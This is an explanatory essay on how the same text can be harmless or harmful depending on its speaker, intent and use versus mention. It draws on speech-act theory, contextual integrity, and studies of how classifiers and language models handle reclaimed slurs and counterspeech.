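# How the speaker's identity changes whether identical text is harmful

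## Why the same words can be harmless from one speaker and harmful from another

Whether a piece of writing does harm depends partly on its words and partly on who produces it, for whom, and why. People take this into account without much thought, but doing so is harder for software that screens messages for abuse or breaches of privacy, because it often has access only to the words. Philosophers of language, privacy scholars and computer scientists have studied the problem.

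A woman writes to a friend about an assault she survived: "He locked the door, and afterwards nobody believed me." A man who harasses her finds the same sentence in one of her public posts and sends it back to her every morning. A journalist quotes it in an article about how the police handle complaints. A chat assistant writes it in a story that a novelist requested.

The survivor is disclosing something, and perhaps asking for help. She chose to reveal it, and her friend should listen. The harasser reveals nothing new, since his target had already published the words, but he is taunting her with them and she never agreed to receive them. Whoever runs the messaging service should stop him. Whether the journalist's article is harmful depends largely on whether the woman agreed to be quoted and whether readers can identify her. The reader can do little except judge the article. The assistant's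 story exposes nobody, provided the woman in it is fictional. If the assistant had instead reproduced a real person's account, with her name, in reply to an unrelated question, she would not have consented, and the company behind the assistant would have to deal with a privacy breach.

Here, a speaker is whoever produces a text in a given exchange, including an assistant. Speaker attribution means deciding who produced a text and how the speaker relates to what it describes. Intent attribution means inferring what the speaker is trying to do with it. Getting one right doesn't guarantee getting the other right, because the harasser might later send the same sentence as part of an apology.

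### What a speaker does with a sentence

In *How To Do Things with Words*, the British philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three acts involved in speaking. The locutionary act is saying certain words with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as warning or ordering. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as frightening someone. In one of Austin's examples, a man says "Shoot her!" (the locution), in doing so urges or orders the hearer to shoot (the illocution), and persuades him to do it (the perlocution). A rough test for telling the last two apart is that a speaker can say "I warn you that" but not "I alarm you that", because alarm is an effect on the hearer that no form of words can guarantee.

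A hearer can understand every word of "It is going to charge", another of Austin's examples, and still not know whether it is a warning. Similarly, "You'll be more punctual in the future", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, may be a prediction, a command or a threat. Philosophers call this aspect of an utterance its force, as distinct from its meaning, and the law of threats has to deal with the same distinction.

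L. J. Cohen argued in 1964 that "I promise to read that novel" is a promise because of what it means, so we don't need a separate notion of force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a sleep-talker, who can say such words without promising anything. Donald Davidson argued that no word or sign could ever guarantee that a speaker is in earnest, because actors and jokers would start using it at once. A filter therefore can't rely on a particular phrase to identify sincere disclosures, because a harasser can copy it.

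Austin noted that a speaker may fail to produce the effect he wants and may produce one he never wanted. So even correctly identifying a speaker's intent doesn't settle whether the words are harmful. In *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 people, 40 of them experts in fields such as content moderation and mental health, about what makes one online harm worse than another. Intent was one of eight considerations they identified, along with the scale of the harm and the vulnerability of the person harmed.

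The journalist's case depends on a different distinction, between use and mention. Using a word means saying something with it, while mentioning it means referring to the word itself or quoting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives the example that "Jim went to Paris" is about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" is about a word. The basic idea is simple, but philosophers have not agreed on an exact definition, and some sentences both use and mention the same words. A reporter who writes that the court found the law "makes no sense" is quoting the judges and also using their words to state what they held. A program can't identify mentions just by looking for quotation marks, since writers sometimes use italics or nothing at all. Mentioning a word is often less harmful than using it, but for slurs, as *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits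 Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) points out, the speaker's own identity can also determine whether the word is harmful.

Fiction is similar to quotation in this respect. Austin set both aside as "not serious" uses of language, in which the ordinary commitments of speech don't apply. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, draws a similar distinction. A sincere assertion is a first-person claim that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both sides know doesn't express the speaker's own views, such as a persuasive essay the user has requested. (Austin used "performative" differently, for utterances like "I promise" that carry out the act they name.) Only sincere assertions can break Anthropic's honesty norms. But a story that doesn't break those norms can still be harmful, so a separate set of principles about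 avoiding harm still applies to it.

### Who may pass what to whom

Speech-act theory is good at describing the harasser's taunt and has much less to offer on privacy. For that the usual tool is contextual integrity, a theory from the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum. Its starting point is that privacy is a matter of appropriate flow, and that secrecy is the wrong thing to measure. As Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, puts it, a flow of personal information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its social setting, and describing a flow takes five parameters:

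- the sender
- the recipient
- the data subject, meaning the person whom the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as "in confidence" or "with the subject's consent"

When a patient tells her doctor about her own symptoms, in confidence, for a check-up, she is both sender and subject. The norms of medicine allow this self-disclosure. They would not allow it if the same information went to her employer instead. Nissenbaum insists on specifying all five values, and cites survey experiments in which people interpreted incomplete descriptions of a data practice differently. She allows a value to be left out when the setting determines it, as a hospital usually does for the data subject.

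The sentence about the locked door has two data subjects, and the man who locked the door presumably never agreed to the sentence being published. Under a theory based entirely on the subject's control, he could veto it. Contextual integrity gives him no such veto, because consent is only one transmission principle among many, and the norms of friendship or of reporting a crime can permit a flow that one of its subjects dislikes. The theory also addresses the excuse that a post was "already public". Nissenbaum compares paper files in a courthouse with the same files online, which hold identical information but have different recipients and terms of access.

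Norms can be bad or out of date, so the theory also requires weighing a new flow of information against the old norm, based on the interests affected, wider moral and political values, and the purpose of the setting. For example, patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors, which defeats the purpose of medicine. The same reasoning can favor disclosing a patient's information when public health officials need to know about an infectious disease.

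The list of five parameters leaves out intent. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add a sixth for how the recipient uses the information, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. The harasser's case illustrates the reason, since he received the woman's post exactly as every other reader did and differed only in what he did next.

Researchers who apply the theory to language models tend to simplify it. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) reviewed nine such works and judged that eight had replaced "appropriate flow" with something easier to measure, such as leaks of sensitive data or compliance with a statute. They argue that legality is a poor substitute because photographing a stranger on a train may be lawful and still violate the stranger's privacy. A filter that blocks every mention of an illness enforces secrecy instead of appropriate flow, since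 it also blocks patients who mention their own illness.

### How a chat records its speakers

Chat assistants keep some record of who is speaking. Developers store a conversation as an ordered list of messages, each labeled with a role. A system message usually holds instructions from the company that built the product. User messages come from the person typing, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from other software, for instance the contents of a web page the assistant has looked up. Before the model computes a reply, the software joins the messages into one long sequence, with markers showing where each message begins and what its role is. The model learns what these markers mean during training.

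Role-sensitive norms permit a text from one role and forbid it from another. For example, a user may describe her own diagnosis, but an assistant should not volunteer a named stranger's. Anthropic similarly holds Claude to a higher standard for output nobody requested than for output a user or business customer asked for. It also treats harm Claude does directly as worse than harm somebody else commits with Claude's help, and compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class that a burglar attends.

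A role identifies the channel, though, and not always the speaker. If the woman pastes the harasser's message into a chat and asks what to do, his words appear under the user role. A web page in a tool message may have a dozen authors. The role also doesn't show whether the user is a survivor, a journalist or the harasser himself.

### What a classifier loses without the speaker

Speaker-blind classifiers, which score a text for harm from its words alone, are common, partly out of necessity. *Hate Speech Criteria*, a 2022 proposal for how researchers should define their task, notes that the text is often the only thing available, even though the speaker's group, purpose and power can change whether it should be judged harmful. To illustrate power, it gives the example of the head of a technology company who disparages female engineers and does more damage than an average person making the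 same remark.

A false positive is a harmless text that the system flags as harmful. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the system flags. Improving one often worsens the other. For example, a filter that flags everything has perfect recall but usually poor precision.

For a given text *t*, the best score a speaker-blind classifier can give is an average over the people who might have sent it:

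P(harm | t) = Σₛ P(s | t) × P(harm | t, s)

To find the overall chance that a text is harmful, we multiply the chance that each kind of speaker sent it by the chance that it is harmful when they do, then add the results. Clues in the wording can help us estimate who sent it, but once the wording is fixed, a better classifier can't improve the result any further.

An invented example shows how ignoring the speaker causes errors. People send the same sentence 100 times. Survivors send 80 of the messages, of which 2 percent are harmful, and harassers send 20, of which 90 percent are harmful. On average, 1.6 + 18 = 19.6 of the messages are harmful, so a classifier that sees only the text gives the sentence a score of 0.196. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags nothing and misjudges 19.6 messages. A system that knew the speaker would flag only the harassers' 20 messages and make 3.6 errors. If harassers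 sent 80 of the messages and survivors sent 20, the score would rise to 0.724 and the text-only classifier would flag everything.

| Invented mix of senders | Information used | Flagged | False positives | Harmful but missed | Total wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 survivors, 20 harassers | text only | 0 | 0 | 19.6 | 19.6 | undefined | 0% |
| 80 survivors, 20 harassers | text and speaker | 20 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 90% | 92% |
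| 20 survivors, 80 harassers | text only | 100 | 27.6 | 0 | 27.6 | 72% | 100% |
| 20 survivors, 80 harassers | text and speaker | 80 | 8.0 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 90% | 99% |

The sentence is the same in both halves of the table. The first mix might be a support forum and the second the inbox of someone with a stalker. In the second, the speaker-blind classifier flags every harmless message a survivor sends. Moving the threshold doesn't help much, because all 100 messages have the same score, so any threshold flags all of them or none. If the filter's operators think a missed attack is five times as bad as a false positive, they should lower the threshold to about 0.17. The filter then flags all of the first mix, including 80.4 harmless messages.

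Speaker attribution has to be fairly accurate to be useful. If the system mistakes survivors for harassers and harassers for survivors 10 percent of the time in the first mix, errors rise from 3.6 to about 12.9. Beyond a mistake rate of roughly 17 percent, most messages labeled "harasser" are harmless, so the label is useless at a threshold of 0.5. Harassers have an incentive to raise the mistake rate by posing as survivors.

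In *COBRA Frames*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) collected remarks from a website where people record everyday slights, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write one offensive and one harmless context for each. For example, "That's a good girl" is harmless from a parent praising a daughter and offensive from a male boss to a female employee. They tested on 344 pairings of remark and context on which three human judges agreed. Calling every remark offensive gives 50 percent accuracy. Their model also scored 50.0 percent without the context, because it gave each remark the same answer in both contexts and so was right in only one of them. With the speaker, listener and situation supplied, the model reached 66.5 percent, and a larger version reached 71.4 percent.

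GPT-3.5 was also given the context but scored only 55.2 percent. Its recall was 99.4 percent and its precision 52.7 percent, so it was flagging nearly everything and evidently made little use of the context. The higher scores are mostly of historical interest, because these models are long out of date and the contexts were tidier than real ones. But any classifier that isn't told who is speaking would still score 50 percent on that test, however capable it is.

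### Texts that are dangerous from anyone

*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) draws on linguistics to argue that offence arises in the interaction, not in the words. That seems right for insults and slights, but it doesn't extend to every kind of harm. Working instructions for a chemical weapon are dangerous because a reader can follow them, and they work equally well whether a terrorist, a chemist or a novelist typed them out, even inside quotation marks. Anthropic gives detailed information of this kind as an example of what Claude may withhold because it is hazardous to third parties.

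The formula easily covers such cases. The speaker matters only when different speakers fall on different sides of the threshold. If a mistake could kill thousands, a sensible threshold might be one in a thousand, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of harm from an honest chemist is already too high. Here, a classifier that ignores the speaker does no worse than one that considers them. Nobody can get past it by lying about who they are, and it doesn't require guessing anyone's race or sexuality, which Zhou and colleagues declined to do, on ethical grounds, for the people who wrote the statements they used.

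Weapons instructions are harmful from almost any writer, but the recipient also matters, since one weapons inspector may properly send them to another over a secure line. With other texts, the speaker's identity matters in some contexts but not others. A home address posted under a call for revenge endangers the resident no matter who posts it, but the resident may share the same address when inviting friends to dinner.

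## Slurs used by the people they target

A gay man who greets his friends with a slur that strangers have shouted at him probably isn't insulting them. Linguists call it reclamation when people use a slur for their own group to express affection, pride or defiance. Reclamation gives researchers an unusually clean way to test how much the speaker matters, because they can keep a sentence fixed, change only its supposed author, and ask people and software to judge it again.

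Philosophers of language disagree about why a slur can work differently when members of the targeted group use it. Claudia Bianchi's echoic account treats reclamation as similar to irony. Someone who says "lovely weather" in a downpour echoes what people say on better days and makes it obvious that she doesn't mean it. On Bianchi's view, a gay man who reclaims an anti-gay slur similarly echoes its hostile use while making it obvious that he rejects the contempt. An outsider could try to do the same, but his hearers would have less reason to believe that he rejects it.

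Robin Jeshion argues that a slur gains an additional meaning when the people it targets reclaim it, through either pride reclamation or insular reclamation. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) gives "queer" as an example of pride reclamation, in which members present the word as an acceptable name for the group. Its example of insular reclamation is the n-word, which members use for camaraderie while still treating it as an unacceptable name for the group.

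These accounts imply different tasks for software. If a reclaimed slur has a second meaning, a program might identify that meaning from the surrounding words, much as it tells a river bank from a savings bank. If the speaker is echoing other people, the program has to infer the speaker's attitude, which is intent attribution and usually harder. Both accounts are compatible with members of a group using the word to insult each other.

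### The same post from an insider and an outsider

*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, by Rebecca Dorn, Lee Kezar and colleagues, contains the fullest test of this kind. They started with three million tweets from about 3,000 users who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. From these they picked posts that seemed to use a slur without hostility but that Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier, had rated highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another ___ coworker". They then filled the blanks with eight slurs, including "queer", "sissy" and "dyke", to create a dataset called QueerReclaimLex.

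Six gender-queer annotators (the researchers' umbrella term for transgender and non-binary people) judged the posts, with two annotators per post. They judged every post once as if the author belonged to the group the slur names, and once as if the author didn't. They rated 15.5 percent of the posts harmful when they assumed an in-group author, and 82.4 percent when they assumed an out-group author.

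Some of that gap comes from the instructions. Nine of the eleven conditions in their definition of harm applied only to outsiders, including using a slur pejoratively and stereotyping a minority. An insider's post counted as harmful only if it made someone reasonably fear injury or defended an oppressive system. The annotators therefore weren't reporting unprompted intuitions. But they still had to judge whether each post became pejorative when an outsider wrote it, and for about a sixth of the posts they didn't say that it did. They also judged some insiders' posts harmful, more often when the author applied the slur to somebody else.

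### How five models judged the posts

Dorn and colleagues tested three language models and two toxicity classifiers, Perspective API and Detoxify, which score text without information about the speaker. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores a text between 0 and 1 for qualities such as toxicity, and publishers and platforms have used it to screen comments. Detoxify does a similar job and was trained on data that Jigsaw released.

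The language models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, each received three versions of the prompt. The first contained the definition of harm and the post. The second added a sentence stating whether an in-group or out-group member had written the post. The third, the longest, also included four worked examples, each with an author, a post, a score and an explanation.

The table gives F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. The "clear insider" rows cover 464 posts whose wording showed that the author belonged to the group, for example through the phrase "some of us".

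| Model and assumed author | Plain prompt | Identity stated | Identity and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, insider | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| LLaMA 2, insider | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Mistral, insider | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5, outsider | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 2, outsider | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mistral, outsider | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5, clear insider | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
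| LLaMA 2, clear insider | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Mistral, clear insider | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

Detoxify scored 0.08 and Perspective API 0.13 on posts by clear insiders, compared with 0.59 and 0.41 on posts by outsiders. Both missed more than half of the harmful posts by outsiders. The classifiers therefore flagged too many insiders' posts and too few outsiders' posts, as one would expect from software that has to give identical text the same score whoever wrote it.

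With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 flagged 97 percent of the harmful insider posts, but only 18 percent of the insider posts it flagged were harmful. Flagging every post would do almost as well, with an F1 of about 0.27.

The very low F1 scores for clear insiders exaggerate the problem. The published recall figures imply that only about 15 of those 464 posts were harmful, so even a classifier that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged just 10 percent of the harmless posts would have an F1 of only 0.37. The share of harmless posts each model flagged is more informative. The rounded figures imply that GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60 percent of them with the plain prompt, 35 percent when the prompt included the author's identity and 20 percent with worked examples. LLaMA 2's rate fell from about 45 percent to 15 with the examples, but adding the author's identity made no difference. Mistral's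 rate fell from nearly 30 percent to about 5, but it also began to miss most of the harmful posts.

Dorn and colleagues write that F1 fell by 19.8 percent on average even when they told the models that the author was an insider. Their tables don't show this. For insiders' posts, stating the author's identity raised GPT-3.5's score by about 0.09 and left the other two models' scores almost unchanged. The figure may come from a different comparison, since scores for clear insiders are on average about 20 points below those for insiders' posts as a whole. Either way, the figure isn't good evidence that telling a model who is speaking makes it perform worse.

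The models gained surprisingly little from being told whether a post's author was an insider or an outsider. Judging by the overall percentages, a program that ignored the text and labeled every outsider's post harmful and every insider's post harmless would agree with the annotators about 84 percent of the time. Its F1 on outsiders' posts would be 0.90, higher than that of any of the models.

One reason is that the models were reacting to particular words. With the plain prompt, the choice of slur alone explained at least 19 percent of the variation in each language model's scores, compared with at most 5 percent for the annotators. Its influence shrank as the prompts included more context. Another likely reason is that the sentence "An ingroup member wrote the following post" leaves the model to work out how that fact bears on a long definition in which most conditions apply only to outsiders.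 The worked examples showed the connection. One was about a customer who wouldn't pay because a "transvestite" was serving her, and it came with an explanation that a trans author may recount being called a slur without doing harm.

That explanation is plausible but untested, because the longest prompt added examples and reasoning together. Some of GPT-3.5's improvement also came from general leniency, since its recall on outsiders' harmful posts dropped from 80 to 53 percent with the examples. LLaMA 2's results are better evidence, because its precision on insiders' posts rose from 18 to 40 percent while it judged outsiders' posts about as well as before.

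All three language models are now very old. Perspective API still works in early December 2026 but will run only until December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure, since researchers also relied on the tool to study online speech and evaluate language models.

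### Newer models and the speaker's identity

Somewhat newer models do respond to the speaker's identity, though often crudely. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4. They kept a joke fixed, swapped the speaker and the listener, and asked each model whether the speaker meant well, scoring a benign intention as −1, an uncertain one as 0 and a malicious one as +1.

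For jokes unrelated to anyone's identity, GPT-4o's average score was 0.20 higher when a White speaker told them to a Black listener than when a Black speaker told them to a White listener, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 0.47 higher. For jokes that mocked a group neither person belonged to, the differences were 0.62 and 0.52.

Kim and colleagues count any difference in verdict based on the speaker's identity as unfair. That seems right for a harmless joke, but it can't be the standard for slurs, where the annotators of QueerReclaimLex thought the author's identity should often change the verdict. The verdict on a slur should depend on whether the speaker belongs to the group it names. A model that only ranks groups by privilege might classify a disabled straight man's use of an anti-gay slur as harmless.

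People rarely state their identity in real posts, so a moderation system would have to find it elsewhere. In *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) ran a competition to see whether profile biographies would help. Nineteen teams tried to detect reclaimed anti-LGBTQ+ slurs in Italian, Spanish and English posts. For Italian and Spanish, teams could submit one system that read only the post and another that also read the author's biography.

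Of the 22 submissions that allow a comparison, 14 did worse with the biography. The organizers had expected it to help. The largest gain was about 0.03 in F1 and the largest loss about 0.15. Some teams blamed uninformative biographies, such as "Music lover" or "Madrid". The result doesn't show that identity is irrelevant, because a biography often doesn't reveal it.

Each system's score was the average of its F1 for reclaimed posts and its F1 for the rest. The best systems scored 0.90 in Italian, 0.78 in Spanish and 0.64 in English, where the winner used Claude 4.5 Haiku. The Italian result is less impressive than it looks, because a system could do well by memorizing a word list. In the test data, some spellings of one Italian slur appeared only in reclaimed posts, while 451 of the 456 posts with the word "trans" were not reclaimed.

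Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to estimate whether each author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, then fed what it had learned into a second model that detected reclaimed slurs. The combination did about as well as a strong standard classifier. A more accurate version would give the platform a list of users who are probably gay or transgender, which could endanger them in many countries. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities because they say it supports surveillance. Platforms could instead ask users to declare their identity, but users could lie.

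### When members of the group disagree

Many researchers have responded to these errors by hiring annotators from the group that a slur targets, assuming that insiders can recognize when it is reclaimed. Chance and colleagues tested that assumption by measuring how often insiders agree. They selected 100 posts each for the n-word, the f-word (an anti-gay slur) and the b-word. Annotators from the targeted groups (Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women, respectively) completed 21 annotation tasks, each covering all the posts for one slur. For each post, they labeled whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory and whom it targeted. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the targeted group and then if the author did not.

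The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much the annotators agreed. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all the questions, it was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Researchers usually consider 0.80 high. The annotators agreed most about whether a use was derogatory, but alpha for that question never exceeded 0.33.

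Some disagreements came from missing background knowledge. Two people gave opposite labels to a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" because only one of them took it as a reference to Beyoncé. Other disagreements were about who counts as an insider. One trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word because they regarded it as belonging to gay men. For that person, "LGBTQIA+" was too broad a category to define insiders.

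The assumed author still made a difference. The annotators' answers work out as follows:

| Slur | Would report if author is an insider | Would report if author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 24% | 54% |
| f-word | 29% | 56% |
| b-word | 41% | 56% |

These gaps are much smaller than the one in QueerReclaimLex, probably mainly because the posts are different. Dorn and colleagues looked for friendly uses, whereas nearly half of the posts here came from a dataset built to train hate-speech detectors, and many of those are hostile no matter who wrote them.

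Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective API's "identity attack" score for each post with the share of annotators who would report it. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 if the author was an insider and 0.14 if the author was an outsider, so the tool in effect treated everyone as an outsider. It never scored a post with the n-word below 0.40. For the f-word, the differences were almost the same, at 0.31 for insiders and 0.30 for outsiders. For the b-word, the scores were closer to the annotators' judgments of insiders, with a difference of 0.18 compared with 0.22 for outsiders. The overall finding that Perspective scores posts as if outsiders wrote them therefore depends almost entirely on the n-word.

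The exact alphas mean little, partly because the samples are tiny. Judging by the number of labels, six people annotated the n-word, six the f-word and nine the b-word, although one passage of the paper swaps the last two figures. The researchers recruited annotators through networks for people working in AI, gave them no training, and say that they don't represent their communities. Some annotators also left many answers for the b-word blank.

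How much annotators disagree evidently depends on the slur, the posts and the instructions. On QueerReclaimLex, pairs of annotators using a detailed definition agreed on 83 percent of insiders' posts. In the MultiPRIDE data, annotators from inside and outside the LGBTQ+ community reached an alpha of 0.60 for Italian but only 0.16 for English.

Disagreement among annotators also affects how we should read the latest test of moderation models. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) had nine systems classify the same 300 posts as reclaimed or derogatory, then compared each verdict with the annotators' majority view. Four of the systems were built for moderation, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Most of the nine date from 2024, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, so even this retest covers models well behind current ones.

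Agreement was poor, with the systems scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 overall on Cohen's kappa, another measure where 0 means chance. They did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly every score was negative. Calling every post reclaimed would have been right about 59 percent of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, both with a longer prompt that defined reclamation and told them to assume an in-group author. The same prompt made Llama 3.1 worse. ShieldGemma improved when the researchers added a line to its policy allowing reclaimed language, but it also became more lenient towards derogatory posts.

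Chance and Chang conclude that these systems fail most on the language of Black communities. They may be right, and Perspective's scores for the n-word also suggest this, but the kappas are weak evidence for it. When the annotators judged whether a slur was reclaimed, their agreement (alpha) was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The models also did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where the annotators agreed no more than they would by chance. Even an excellent model can't reliably match a majority vote that would probably change with six different annotators.

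This is a serious problem for the proposal that in-group membership should settle the label. If it means that annotators from the group should decide, someone still has to choose which annotators and how to count their votes. Chance and colleagues measured how far Perspective's verdicts on the n-word were from the annotators', on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming an in-group author. The distance was 0.27 when one objection was enough to make a post hate speech, and 0.74 when it took a majority. Perspective's measured performance therefore depends heavily on the counting rule, and an annotator doesn't know which rule is right by virtue of being Black.

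If the proposal means that any post by a group member is acceptable, it conflicts with the answers of members of these groups, who would still report between a quarter and two-fifths of insiders' posts. An author's membership should make a moderator less likely to remove a post, by an amount that depends on the slur, but it shouldn't guarantee that the post stays up.

Chance and Chang suggest sending such cases to human reviewers and involving the communities in writing the policy. Human review would help with posts that a classifier misreads, such as one about smoking that uses the British word for cigarettes. It would help less when insiders disagree about a post, because the outcome would depend on the reviewer. Platforms could instead let each reader choose what to filter, so that nobody has to decide for the whole group. But most such filters look for words or toxicity scores, so they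 also ignore who is speaking. A Black user who turned on an "n-word" filter to avoid racist abuse would also lose friendly messages from other Black users.

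## Quoted words and the speaker's intent

A filter that looks for a slur also catches people who repeat the slur to object to it. They are mentioning the word rather than using it, and their purpose matters more than the group they belong to. The same thing happens with hateful or false claims that contain no slur, because someone who answers a lie about vaccines usually has to repeat part of it.

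Researchers call such replies counterspeech, meaning posts that try to counteract someone else's harmful speech. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, give the example of a user who calls the Covid vaccine "an experimental gene therapy" and another who replies that this claim "is inaccurate". The noun "claim" attributes the words to someone else, and "inaccurate" rejects them. Other cues include quotation marks, reporting verbs and commands such as "stop saying that".

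Some replies have hardly any cues. In another pair, a user complains that schools force-feed children "nonsense" about Islam, and the reply asks what "being forced fed" means and says its writer has seen nothing like it. Cues can also mislead, since writers often use "some people say" to introduce a rumor they want to spread.

### Testing whether models notice a mention

Gligorić and colleagues built their test from existing collections that pair harmful statements with replies. Experts had written the replies to hate, while the replies to misinformation came from social media users and recruited participants. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words that a statement and its reply shared averaged 3.44 words. Two annotators checked a sample of 160 texts and found that the original statements always used the harmful language and the replies always mentioned it.

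The models had two tasks. In the first, they read a definition of use and mention and decided which a text contained. In the second, they decided whether a text was hateful, or whether it was misinformation. They saw each text without the post it answered or any information about its author.

| Model and topic | Mentions mistaken for uses | Uses mistaken for mentions | Replies wrongly flagged as harmful |
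|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, hate | 18.0% | 14.8% | 25.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, hate | 6.8% | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4, hate | 20.0% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, misinformation | 34.4% | 40.1% | 26.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, misinformation | 8.1% | 49.8% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4, misinformation | 23.4% | 3.9% | 10.2% |

GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall, but it still mistook at least a fifth of the mentions for uses. GPT-3.5 Turbo made that mistake less often, largely because it answered "mention" too readily. As a result, it labeled half of the real misinformation as mentions. Older classifiers did worse on the second task. Perspective API's toxicity score flagged 20 percent of the replies to hate, and a model trained to detect fake news flagged 98 percent of the replies to misinformation.

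Gligorić and colleagues argue that failing to recognize a mention causes a model to wrongly flag the text. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the replies in which it had missed a mention, compared with 4.5 percent of the others. That gap comes mostly from misinformation. For hate alone, the figures were 12.5 and 6.9 percent, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37). Some texts may also be so hard that a model makes both errors without one causing the other.

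The models also reacted to particular words. GPT-4 flagged 12 percent of the replies that countered hatred of Jews but about 1 percent of those that defended women or migrants. With misinformation, it tended to flag replies containing "vaccine", "gene" and even "please", and to accept those containing "fake" or "lying", so a polite, factual correction was more likely to be flagged than an angry one. (One formula in the paper reverses the flagged and accepted groups, but the discussion makes the direction clear.)

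Surprisingly, quotation marks seemed to make GPT-4 more likely to flag replies to hate and misinformation. It flagged 29 percent of the replies to hate that contained them and 7 percent of those that didn't. The proposed explanation is that people quote word for word when the original is especially nasty. But the published percentages imply that only seven replies to hate had quotation marks, so the 29 percent represents two replies. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 flagged five of the 20 with quotation marks and about 10 percent of those without.

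### Teaching the distinction in the prompt

The remedy was a longer prompt with definitions of use and mention, a statement that quoting hate to rebut it isn't hateful, five worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. With this prompt, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 1.55 percent of the replies to hate, down from 8.89 percent. For replies to misinformation, the rate fell from 10.21 to 4.18 percent. Detection of harmful material also fell slightly, from 80.0 to 77.6 percent for hate and from 92.0 to 89.6 percent for misinformation.

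This is better evidence that confusing use with mention causes wrong flags than the correlation is, although step-by-step reasoning may have helped for other reasons. The instruction alone and the examples alone each reduced wrong flags by 28 to 48 percent. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo were less encouraging than the paper suggests. Its wrong flags on misinformation fell by 73 percent, but it also caught 27 percent less real misinformation.

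The examples may have partly taught the models that text condemning something is harmless, but abusive people can write condemnations too. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people tend to challenge those they disagree with politically, that they can use counterspeech to harass opponents, and that the remedy might let through harmful posts that take the form of counterspeech. If 300 strangers each messaged a teenager to correct the same foolish post, every message might pass as counterspeech, even though she would receive all 300.

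### Later measurements

GPT-4 is now several generations old. Later tests used other models and other texts, so they can't be lined up to show a trend.

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, varied the definition of hate speech in the prompt and tested three small open models on three datasets, including HateCheck, a collection of short sentences that each test one skill. More detailed definitions sometimes helped, but not consistently across models and datasets, so GPT-4's improvement with a longer prompt may not carry over to every model. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, adapted HateCheck to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and report that models struggled with counterspeech.

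Commercial moderation services also wrongly flag counterspeech, though it's hard to say how often. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent over five million queries to five services in 2024, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. They read 928 texts that the services had flagged and the datasets had labeled harmless. Counterspeech made up 6 to 9 percent of each service's false positives. That share depends partly on how much counterspeech the datasets contained, so it isn't the rate at which the services flag counterspeech.

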